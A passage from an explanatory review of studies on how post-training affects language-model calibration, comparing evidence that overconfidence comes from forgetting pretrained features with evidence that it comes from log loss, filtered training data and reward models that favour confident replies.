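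Hu and colleagues also measured confidence directly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Gemma-3 models' mean confidence rose from around 40% before post-training to over 90% after, while Gemma-3-12B got about a third of the questions right both times. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model's accuracy improved from 54% to 63%, but its ECE worsened from 0.02 to 0.33.

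So interference can't have caused most of the overconfidence here by lowering accuracy. It could still have raised confidence directly, but three families of models err in the same direction, which we would expect from a training objective that favors confidence and have no particular reason to expect from interference.

The Llama result suggests that the loss of calibration depends heavily on the developer's choices. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size and were tested on the same questions, but ECE rose by 0.13 for Llama and 0.39 for Qwen. Turning a base model into an assistant therefore doesn't always make it severely overconfident, although it isn't clear from this comparison which part of Meta's or Alibaba's procedure caused the difference.

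Post-training doesn't worsen calibration on every task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs on 500 examples of intent classification, in which the model identifies what kind of request a user is making. ECE was worse after post-training in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 0.220 to 0.085, whereas on MMLU-Pro it rose from 0.04 to 0.47 for the same pair.

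Both studies used the same weights, so their results must differ because of the tasks and how the researchers measured confidence. The intent study used the probability of the whole generated answer and gave the models no worked examples. Its base models were poorly calibrated, which left room for improvement. This poor calibration may be because a base model without worked examples has to guess the answer's format, and the log-loss argument only predicts good calibration on text that resembles the pretraining data. ECE is noisy when computed on only 500 examples, but a drop of 0.135 is probably too large to be noise.

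### Free-form answers grouped by meaning

Probabilities of option letters are a narrow test, because people rarely ask an assistant multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues instead sampled free-form answers and measured confidence by how often the answers had the same meaning. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two question sets contained math problems and two contained factual questions. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning, and each included five examples in the desired style.

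Even base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated on direct answers, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

One comparison separates two stages of post-training, using public versions of Mistral-7B with supervised fine-tuning alone and with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the supervised version were both better calibrated. The argument from log loss predicts this order, but the idea that calibration is forgotten like any other old skill does not. However, this is only one model lineage, and results differ in others.

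Prompting alone can make a model poorly calibrated. The base models that became underconfident when they reasoned step by step on math had the same weights as when they answered immediately, so forgetting can't explain the change. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and overconfident on a set of mostly competition problems. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with an assistant that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of training and reasoning.

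Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation by training small add-on modules for five Qwen2.5 base models. Each module had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The modules did worst where the base model was poorly calibrated, mainly in step-by-step reasoning. This supports their explanation of why base models are calibrated in some cases, but the experiment didn't test why post-training changes calibration, since it used only base models.

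### The chat format and a model's own answers

Released assistants differ from base models in format as well as in weights. Developers train them on conversations formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's messages from the assistant's replies. If researchers test the assistant with the template and the base model without it, they can't tell how much of the difference in calibration comes from the template and how much from the weights.

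Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of post-training and the chat template by testing post-trained models both with and without the template. They tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, with a smaller and a larger pair each from Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Averaged over the six pairs, token-probability ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models with the base model's plain prompt, and 0.220 for the post-trained models with the template. Post-training accounts for about 83% of the increase and the template for the rest. The average Brier score also got worse at each step, from 0.153 to 0.217 to 0.232, even though accuracy improved.

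The researchers then asked the models explicitly for their confidence, presenting each of the four options in turn and asking whether it was correct. One measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to answering "true". Average ECE for P(True) rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the post-trained models with the template. Gemma 3 4B is an extreme case, rising from 0.02 to 0.65, but without it the average still rises from 0.11 to 0.21.

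P(True), the probability a model puts on "true" when asked whether an answer is correct, helps to answer the objection that an assistant's token probabilities are no longer estimates of correctness. An assistant does better if it always gives its best answer, which can explain a high probability on the letter B but not a high P(True) for B. Post-training made P(True) less calibrated too, so the loss of calibration does not come only from treating answer probabilities as beliefs.

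In their main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They again used all four options, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers attributed to it. The table gives the average difference between the two placements. Positive values mean higher confidence or worse calibration when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

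| Kind of confidence | Difference in mean confidence | Difference in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on math problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without options, where the average differences ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points. GPT-5.2, a closed model, gave its own answers 7.6 to 22.2 points more confidence.

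A model could be justified in having some extra confidence in its own answers, because it usually chooses an answer that seemed likely, so the choice is evidence for that answer. That evidence is misleading when a researcher planted the answer, so the multiple-choice test may make the model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. But the four options exclude one another, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's message.

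Moving the answer changes no weights, yet it lowered ECE, in some cases to about the base model's level. At least some of the overconfidence therefore depends on how the question frames the answer. This doesn't prove that the model's uncertainty information survived post-training. When confidence is too high almost everywhere, any prompt that lowers it for all answers improves both ECE and the Brier score, even if the new confidence scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The experiment also can't show that post-training created the preference for the model's own answers, since the base models had no assistant turn to compare.

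### Confidence in words

Early work suggested that post-trained models could avoid the problem by stating their confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, science exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. They measured sampled confidence from ten answers to each question and compared it with the probability that the model stated with its answer.

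For the OpenAI models, the stated probability was usually better calibrated. On trivia, ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.068 in ChatGPT and from 0.078 to 0.024 in GPT-4. On science questions, ChatGPT's ECE fell only from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.065. Tian and colleagues square the gap in each bin, so these values aren't comparable with ECE elsewhere.

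A lower ECE did not always mean a more useful confidence score. On trivia, Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.071, against 0.151 for sampled confidence. Stated confidence was therefore closer to the model's accuracy on average, but it was no better at picking out the right answers. Its Brier score after temperature scaling was worse, at 0.186 against 0.156. Tian and colleagues also calculated how accurate the model would be if it answered only its most confident questions, averaged over different cutoffs. This measure was 0.793 for stated confidence and 0.865 for sampled confidence. Part of that gap may come from the answers themselves, because the most common of ten answers tends to be right more often than a single one.

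Tian and colleagues also compared the token probabilities of Llama-2-70B before and after RLHF. Both ECE and the measure based on accuracy at different cutoffs generally got worse. This is one of the few comparisons of released models that goes beyond average confidence, but the second measure also reflects overall accuracy, so a worse score doesn't necessarily mean a loss of resolution.

Later results for stated confidence are less encouraging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages had a higher ECE than P(True) in all six post-trained models they tested. Tian and colleagues had found the reverse in ChatGPT on all three of their question sets. The newer test asked about wrong options as well as the model's preferred one, which penalizes a model that gives a high number to almost any option. Kim and Kang found that which kind of confidence is better calibrated also depends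 on the prompt, even when only the text before the answer changes.

The base models in this test also stated inaccurate percentages. Their average ECE was 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the post-trained models with the chat template. Almost two thirds of the final error was there before post-training, so poor stated confidence in an assistant is mostly not a result of forgetting. The base models' error fits the point that log loss doesn't reward a base model for stating accurate percentages about itself.

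Evidence on frontier models is scarce. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that in the original study of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stated confidence exceeded accuracy in every model. Both that study and the GPT-5.2 experiment tested models after post-training. The nine recent developer reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed contain no calibration figures. Outsiders usually can't compare a closed model before and after post-training, because the developer offers only the post-trained version.

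### Bundled stages and undisclosed data

Comparing a released assistant with its base model shows only the combined effect of several training stages, but a few developers publish a checkpoint after each stage. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) uses such checkpoints from Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B, and counts confident errors while keeping answers at about three tokens. There were 63 in the base model (0.28% of answers), 258 after supervised fine-tuning (1.16%) and 621 after DPO (2.79%). Supervised fine-tuning roughly quadrupled the errors, but DPO added more of them, so which stage did more harm depends on whether one compares ratios or absolute increases. The count is not a calibration score, because confident errors also become more common if a model gives more confident answers overall, including correct ones.

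*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, significantly damaged calibration, and that three epochs of RLHF afterwards did little further harm. It also found that synthetic training data with an unrepresentative distribution did more damage than other data. The loss function is the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. *BaseCal* (2026), which plots calibration for successive checkpoints of the open model Olmo2, cites evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF both lead to overconfidence.

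These results differ from the Mistral comparison, in which most of the calibration loss occurred during DPO. The studies used different models, data and measures of confidence, any of which could explain the difference. Comparing checkpoints after each stage also doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. When a developer moves from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, the examples, learning rate and number of updates usually change along with the loss function. DPO also starts from a model already altered by supervised fine-tuning, so calibration loss that appears during DPO may depend on the earlier stage.

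For models that reason before they answer, how post-training methods rank can depend on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation before, during and after the chain of thought. The reinforcement learning model was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but once it had finished, its confidence was the best of the three at identifying reliable reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, good and bad reasoning ended with similar confidence. After on-policy distillation, bad reasoning ended with higher confidence than good reasoning, so keeping only the most confident attempts made the final answers worse.

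Another problem is that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omits how the company built its dataset and what training method it used. If reward caused the overconfidence, the overconfidence should be strongest on tasks that resemble the rewarded ones, but outsiders can't check this without knowing which tasks were rewarded. Nor can they rule out overfitting without knowing how many examples the developers used and how often they repeated them. To distinguish these causes, researchers have to run the training themselves and change the data, the objective or the number of updates one at a time.

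## Experiments that attribute overconfidence to forgotten features

The study that most directly attributes overconfidence to catastrophic forgetting is by He and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2023. They trained RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with about 110 million parameters, to classify pairs of sentences. The training used log loss throughout, with no human preferences or rewards, so a reward for sounding sure can't explain the overconfidence they found. This makes the study useful for examining the role of forgetting, although results from a small classifier may not carry over to a large model trained with reinforcement learning.

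### From missing words to sentence pairs

RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in hidden words. Its encoder turns a passage into vectors called features, and its output layer, or head, turns the features at each hidden position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a classifier, researchers replace this head with a new one that has an output for each label, then train the encoder and the new head together on labeled examples.

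He and colleagues first measured how well the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy at filling in hidden words. They report ECE in percentage points, so 10 means 0.10. With 15% of the tokens hidden, ECE ranged from 2.68 to 7.52 across seven datasets, most of them unlike the pretraining text. With half of the tokens hidden, it ranged from 4.30 to 10.12. They concluded that the pretrained features represent uncertainty well even on unfamiliar text.

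They then fine-tuned the model on QQP, a dataset of about 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. During training they tracked its average confidence on new Quora pairs, pairs of tweets from TwitterPPDB, and Wikipedia text from WikiText-103. Confidence rose on all three. It was highest on the Wikipedia text, where it reached nearly 100% after three passes through the training data, even though this text has nothing to do with the task. The features also changed, so that texts from different sources, which the pretrained encoder had kept apart, became much harder to distinguish.

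He and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to fine-tuning distorting the features that would have marked a text as unfamiliar. If so, methods that preserve those features should improve calibration, especially on data unlike the training set.

### Ways to preserve the features

Three of the methods they tested freeze all the encoder's pretrained weights and train only small additions. Adapters are small layers inserted throughout the network. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to the weight matrices of the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors that the attention layers use as additional input.

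Another method lets all the weights change but adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2$ to the loss, where $w$ is the vector of weights and $w_0$ is its pretrained value. The penalty pulls the weights toward their pretrained values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them toward zero. This is a simpler form of weight consolidation that treats every weight as equally important.

Mixout also pulls weights toward their pretrained values, but does it randomly. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, designed it to make fine-tuning on small datasets more stable. At each training step it selects neurons with probability p and temporarily gives their outgoing connections the pretrained weights. The effect is easiest to see with one weight w whose pretrained value is u. The network uses u with probability p, and otherwise uses

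$$w + \frac{p}{1-p}(w-u)$$

The overshoot keeps the average at w. The variance is $\frac{p}{1-p}(w-u)^2$, so if the loss L is quadratic with curvature m, the expected loss is

$$L(w) + \frac{m}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}(w-u)^2$$

Mixout therefore acts as a penalty on distance from the pretrained weight. He and colleagues set p to 0.9, so p/(1−p) is 9. Because m is the curvature of the new task's loss, the penalty, unlike the one in weight consolidation, doesn't depend on how much a weight mattered for earlier learning.

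To test whether Mixout preserves accuracy on an old task, Lee and colleagues trained a small network on one set of handwritten digits and then on another. With Mixout, accuracy on the first set fell less than with dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off neurons, but it still fell from 99.2% to about 72%.

The last method is joint training, a form of replay in which the model keeps training on the masked-word task while it learns to classify. The training loss is the classification loss plus a weighted masked-word loss. One version hides words in the classification data, and another in WikiText-103, which is part of the pretraining text. He and colleagues usually combined the WikiText version with distillation, which trains the model to match the pretrained model's probabilities for each hidden word rather than to predict the original word. Both versions also include a small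 penalty on the size of the features.

### Large gains on tweets, mixed results elsewhere

The researchers trained classifiers for three tasks and tested each on data like its training set and on a less familiar dataset. Classifiers judge whether one sentence follows from another in SNLI and MNLI, and choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence in SWAG and HellaSWAG. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

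| Method | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI (unfamiliar) | QQP (familiar) | TwitterPPDB (unfamiliar) | SWAG (familiar) | HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 9.84 | 3.25 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.46 | 8.02 | 4.20 | 5.76 |
| Decay toward pretrained weights | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 8.01 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
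| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
| Joint training on task text | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 6.49 | 0.91 | 7.64 |
| Joint training on WikiText with distillation | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |

Most of the results fit the prediction. The clearest case is TwitterPPDB, where ECE was 10.09 after full fine-tuning, 8.01 with decay toward the pretrained weights, 5.75 with Mixout and 1.27 with joint training on WikiText. Joint training didn't lower accuracy there (86.5%, against 86.2% for full fine-tuning), but Mixout lowered it to 83.7%.

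The results on SWAG don't fit the forgetting explanation. Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning all made calibration worse on it, and adapters also made it worse on HellaSWAG. These are the three methods that leave every pretrained weight in the encoder unchanged, so preserving the weights is not enough to preserve calibration. They also learned the task less well, with LoRA scoring 80.0% on SWAG and full fine-tuning scoring 84.0%.

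The ECE of 1.27 comes from several changes at once. Joint training on WikiText without distillation gave 2.86 on TwitterPPDB, so most of the improvement over full fine-tuning came before distillation was added. Adding distillation to the version trained on task text lowered ECE only from 6.49 to 6.06 on TwitterPPDB and raised it from 7.64 to 10.08 on HellaSWAG. This fits poorly with the forgetting account, because distillation is the most direct way of keeping a model close to its pretrained predictions.

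The methods were also tuned differently. He et al. chose the settings for joint training using validation data from both the familiar and the unfamiliar datasets. They chose learning rates for adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning based on accuracy on familiar data. Some of the gap between joint training's 1.27 and LoRA's 8.55 may therefore come from this difference in tuning.

### Calibration at two different tasks

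A bigger problem with the inference is that He and colleagues measured calibration on different tasks before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained model chose among tens of thousands of tokens to fill a hidden position, while the fine-tuned model used a new head to choose among two to four labels. The pretrained model was never calibrated at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, because it had no head for that task.

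The tasks are so different that I wouldn't read much into the changes in ECE, but a direct comparison would suggest that fine-tuning improves calibration on familiar data. ECE falls from 2.99 to 2.21 on SNLI, from 4.23 to 2.44 on QQP and from 5.67 to 1.38 on SWAG. It rises only on the unfamiliar datasets, and TwitterPPDB, which has the highest ECE of them after fine-tuning, already had the highest masked-word ECE before it.

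The usual test for forgetting is to put the old head back on the fine-tuned encoder and measure masked-word ECE again. He and colleagues don't report this result in the paper or its appendix. They show that the features changed, but not that the model's calibration on masked-word prediction got worse. They also report only accuracy and ECE, so the effect on resolution is unknown.

Other researchers have run similar tests without measuring calibration. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, then measured its perplexity at filling in missing words. Perplexity rose only a little when fine-tuning had succeeded. The damage was in the top layers, and restoring the pretrained weights in about 10 of the 24 layers often undid it.

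*BERTnesia* (2021) found that the damage depends on the new task. It trained a fresh masked-word head on each fine-tuned encoder to see how well the features still supported predicting masked words. Log loss was 2.12 for the original BERT, 2.06 after training to rank search results, 2.78 and 2.93 after two kinds of question answering, and 3.76 after training to recognize names. Fine-tuning can therefore leave the old ability almost intact or damage it badly, and we would have to measure the Quora classifier to know which happened to it.

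Apparent forgetting can also be a problem with confidence. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image classifiers on only some of the classes they could already recognize. In one example, accuracy on the other classes fell from about 23% to 3%. Yet the features still separated those classes, often better than before. Fine-tuning had made the logits of the fine-tuned classes too large, and adding one constant to the other logits recovered the lost accuracy. This is the reverse of He and colleagues' explanation, because the features survived and the scale of the outputs was wrong. The result may not transfer fully to RoBERTa, because Mai and colleagues mostly used a plain form of gradient descent and saw noticeable damage with poorly chosen settings for Adam, the family of optimizers that He and colleagues used.

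### Overconfidence with nothing to forget

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) is the source of the datasets and one of the baselines in He and colleagues' study. It also tested two models that had no language-model pretraining, and so had no pretrained language features to lose. On TwitterPPDB, their ECE was 9.79 and 8.38, compared with 9.55 for fine-tuned RoBERTa. So in the case where preserving features seemed to help most, models with no such features to forget had about the same calibration error.

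This doesn't rule out forgetting in RoBERTa, which might have started with an advantage and lost it. RoBERTa kept a clear advantage on the other unfamiliar datasets. Its ECE on MNLI was 3.62, compared with 8.79 and 12.78 for the models without pretraining. On HellaSWAG, its ECE was 11.93, compared with 40.37 and 19.57 for those models.

A simpler explanation for the TwitterPPDB result is that log loss favors calibration only on data like the training data. Quora questions and tweets differ in style, and their labels may differ in meaning too, since Desai and Durrett describe TwitterPPDB as counting tweets as paraphrases if they share a link. The temperature that best corrected RoBERTa was 1.39 on Quora pairs and 2.79 on tweets. A temperature fitted on Quora pairs therefore corrected too little on tweets, lowering ECE only from 9.55 to 7.86.

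The near-certainty on Wikipedia text has other possible explanations. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common kind of network is almost always highly confident on inputs far from its training data, whether or not it was pretrained. This result is only suggestive here because it covers networks that compute piecewise linear functions, and RoBERTa does not. The confident answer might also be reasonable. If the classifier labels a Wikipedia passage as "not two versions of the same question", that label is hard to call wrong.

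Overfitting is another candidate explanation. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the pretrained models RoBERTa and T5 without attaching a new head. They turned each classification example into a sentence with a missing word, and the word the model filled in gave the label. Confidence still kept rising on both right and wrong answers after accuracy had leveled off, so the effect doesn't require a new head. Larger adapters also raised ECE without improving accuracy much. Pretrained models were also more confident in their wrong answers than models trained from random weights, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretrained features limit confidence.

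### Remedies that don't target pretrained features

If forgetting is the main cause of overconfidence, methods that ignore the pretrained model should do noticeably worse than methods that preserve it. Mixup ignores it and trains on blends of two examples with blended labels. A blend that is 70% a matching pair and 30% a non-matching pair has a target of 0.7, so the model is trained to give intermediate probabilities. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022) blends examples that are easy for the model with ones that are hard for it.

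Their method gave RoBERTa an ECE of 3.94 on TwitterPPDB. Temperature scaling lowered it to 1.89, close to the 1.27 from joint training. He and colleagues themselves compared Mixup with joint training on WikiText. Mixup had a higher ECE on SNLI, MNLI, QQP and TwitterPPDB, but a lower one on SWAG (1.12 against 1.94) and HellaSWAG (1.86 against 5.23).

Label smoothing, an even simpler method, replaces a target of 1 for the right label with, say, 0.9 and divides the rest among the other labels. Desai and Durrett found that this alone cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14. But it raised ECE on SWAG, the familiar data, from 1.76 to 8.81, so it mostly lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar data alike. Adding it to joint training also cut ECE on HellaSWAG from 5.23 to 1.62, so much of the best result on that dataset came from label smoothing.

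Mixup and label smoothing might preserve pretrained features as a side effect, in which case forgetting could still explain the overconfidence. Showing this would require measuring the features under each method. Conversely, methods designed to prevent forgetting may work for some other reason. Lee and colleagues found that one such method, Mixout, made fine-tuning more stable, and prevention of forgetting became the accepted explanation. Mosbach and colleagues then showed that forgetting accompanied the failures in unstable runs but didn't cause them. Those runs had failed to learn even the new task because the gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished.

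### Later tests of LoRA

LoRA has had the most follow-up, and later studies have not consistently found that it gives better calibration than full fine-tuning. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared the two methods on RoBERTa. LoRA had a lower ECE on a question-answering task (3.6 versus 7.2) but a higher ECE on movie reviews (4.6 versus 3.5) and a small inference dataset (12.4 versus 10.4), though the two increases are within the variation between runs. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) tested larger models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, on hate speech classification. It found no significant difference in calibration between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and LoRA tended toward overconfidence. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) also reports overconfidence after fine-tuning with LoRA, and reduces it by averaging the predictions of several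 LoRA models.

LoRA doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, so these results don't count against the forgetting account. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that models fine-tuned with LoRA still forget, and that they forget more the better they learn the new task. LoRA's lower ECE in some of He and colleagues' tests may come partly from learning less, since its accuracy was lower than full fine-tuning's on five of the six datasets, all but HellaSWAG. Prashant and colleagues found the same trade-off in a generative model. Some methods that give certain training examples less weight protected the Brier score better than their own method did, but models trained with those methods learned much less of the new task.

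## Experiments that attribute overconfidence to the training objective

If the training objective itself raises a model's confidence, a network trained from random weights should also become overconfident, and using a different loss or reward should change the degree of overconfidence.

### Networks that are best calibrated early in training

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked calibration while they trained several networks. One was ResNet-50, an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small images in ten classes). ECE on held-out images was lowest around epoch 60 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). After that, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE climbed, reaching 0.034 on test images at 94.6% accuracy. The exact timing may depend on the training schedule, since the researchers also first cut the learning rate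 at epoch 60.

Llama3-8B followed the same pattern when fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions. Between an early and a late training step, its accuracy on SciQ, another science question set, rose from 93.0% to 93.4%, while its ECE more than doubled, from 0.028 to 0.063. The effect was milder in Qwen3-8B-Base, whose accuracy rose by 1.4 points while its ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.031.

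Log loss can produce this pattern without any forgetting, through the overfitting that Guo et al. and Błasiok et al. described in image classifiers. A network can keep lowering its loss on training examples it already gets right by becoming more confident, even after its confidence no longer matches its accuracy on new images.

The ResNet-50 was trained from scratch, so it had no pretrained calibration to lose. The images, labels and loss also stayed the same throughout, so no new task interfered with an old one. Someone who favors the forgetting account could still reply that the network forgot the calibration it had at epoch 60. Xie and colleagues use similar language when they write that the early model's "uncertainty awareness" is gradually lost. They split the images into certain and uncertain groups by the early model's confidence, and with ordinary training, the average confidence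 of the uncertain group later came close to that of the certain group. Some information may well have disappeared from the network's confidence, although part of the rise could be justified, since accuracy also improved.

The reply is stronger for Llama3-8B, which did have pretrained calibration. To preserve the early model's uncertainty, Xie and colleagues freeze a copy of the early model and add two penalties to the log loss. One is the KL divergence from the early model's predictions. The other is the KL divergence from a second set of probabilities, which they compute from how close an example's early features are to the average features of each class. If the penalties have weights α and β, and the two sets of probabilities give the right answer a and b, then on an example that the network can fit exactly, the total loss is lowest when the right answer has probability

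$$\frac{1+\alpha a+\beta b}{1+\alpha+\beta}$$

Without the penalties, this would be 1. With both weights at 0.3, the top of the recommended range, it is 0.85 if a and b are both 0.6, and 0.996 if they are both 0.99. The anchor therefore works like label smoothing that softens the target more on examples that were hard for the early model.

The table shows ECE for Llama3-8B after fine-tuning on each of three question sets.

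| Training method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.172 | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| Label smoothing | 0.152 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| Anchor to a late model | 0.097 | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| Anchor to an early model | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

The early anchor changed accuracy by at most half a point. It also improved calibration on unfamiliar questions. After fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, ECE on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, was 0.125 with the anchor and 0.254 without it. With Llama3.1-8B, plain label smoothing had a slightly lower ECE than the anchor on ARC-Easy and SciQ, but the anchor did better on both when the researchers computed ECE using bins with equal numbers of answers.

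On ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, the best anchor was Llama3-8B before any fine-tuning. The forgetting account predicts this, because on that account the model had useful uncertainty at the start, and staying close to its original predictions preserved it. But the anchor also gives the model softer targets, so its success doesn't show which of the two effects mattered. I think the ResNet result favors the objective as the explanation, since log loss on repeated examples was enough to produce the pattern, but it doesn't rule out that forgetting also contributed in Llama3-8B.

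### Fine-tuning on questions the model can already answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuning on familiar material caused more overconfidence than fine-tuning on unfamiliar material. If overconfidence came from overwriting what a model knows, unfamiliar material should do the most harm, because the model has to change more to learn it. The researchers sampled Llama3-8B's answers to questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and labeled each question as known or unknown depending on whether the model got it right. They then built six training sets of the same size, ranging from all unknown to all known questions.

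Calibration worsened as the training set included more known questions. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to raise ECE. The pattern also held on ARC-Challenge and on MathQA, a set of math problems, neither of which was in the training data. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps but its confidence kept rising. When it trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

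Training on known questions also reduced resolution. Afterward, the model's average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. At step 600 its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

Wang and colleagues explain the result by how quickly a model absorbs data that agrees with what it already knows. The way they selected the questions suggests a more specific explanation. Suppose a model's first choice is right on 70% of all questions. If it trains only on the ones it gets right, the labels match its first choice 100% of the time. Log loss is lowest when confidence matches accuracy on the training set, so training pushes the model's confidence toward 1. Unknown questions have the opposite effect, because their labels usually differ from the model's first choice. A proper loss can therefore produce overconfidence when researchers filter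 the training data by whether the model was right.

The same pattern appeared in Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and in Llama3-8B when the researchers updated all its weights instead of using LoRA. All of these models were already instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the results concern further damage to post-trained models, not the original loss of the base model's calibration.

Removing 25% of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, so removal alone was not a reliable fix. Wang and colleagues instead keep all the questions and penalize confidence, for example with label smoothing, only on questions where the model's current loss is low. This cut ECE from 0.112 to 0.025 on OpenBookQA and from 0.165 to 0.048 on ARC-Challenge, and slightly raised accuracy on both. Temperature scaling reduced ECE only to 0.099 and 0.123. Applying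 the penalty to every question, or to a random selection of the same size, lowered accuracy. The method improves calibration without doing anything to preserve what the model learned earlier, such as keeping it close to its original weights or predictions.

### Reward models that give confident answers higher scores

In RLHF, a learned reward model replaces the fixed labels, and it can have its own biases. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models for a bias toward confidence, using pairs of better and worse replies from a reward-model benchmark. The first test compared two copies of the same reply, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models clearly tended to score the more confident copy higher, whether the reply was the better or the worse one of its pair. When the worse reply had high stated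 confidence and the better reply had low stated confidence, the models chose the worse reply much more often than before.

Preference datasets rarely contain stated confidence scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn this bias from explicit examples. They may have learned it from people's preference for a confident tone, though the experiment doesn't test this.

To test whether the bias affects the language model, Leng and colleagues trained a corrected reward model on the same kind of copies, so that it preferred high confidence on the better reply and low confidence on the worse one. They then did three reinforcement learning runs on a version of Llama3-8B that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. In two of the runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence when the model answered directly, including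 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

| Llama3-8B | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 |
| Ordinary reward model, no confidence prompts | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 |
| Ordinary reward model, confidence prompts | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 |
| Corrected reward model, confidence prompts | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same starting model and prompts, and only the reward model differs. The corrected reward model gave a lower ECE on all six of the study's question sets, and did so for Mistral-7B too. Interference from learning to follow instructions would have been present in both runs, so it can't easily explain the difference.

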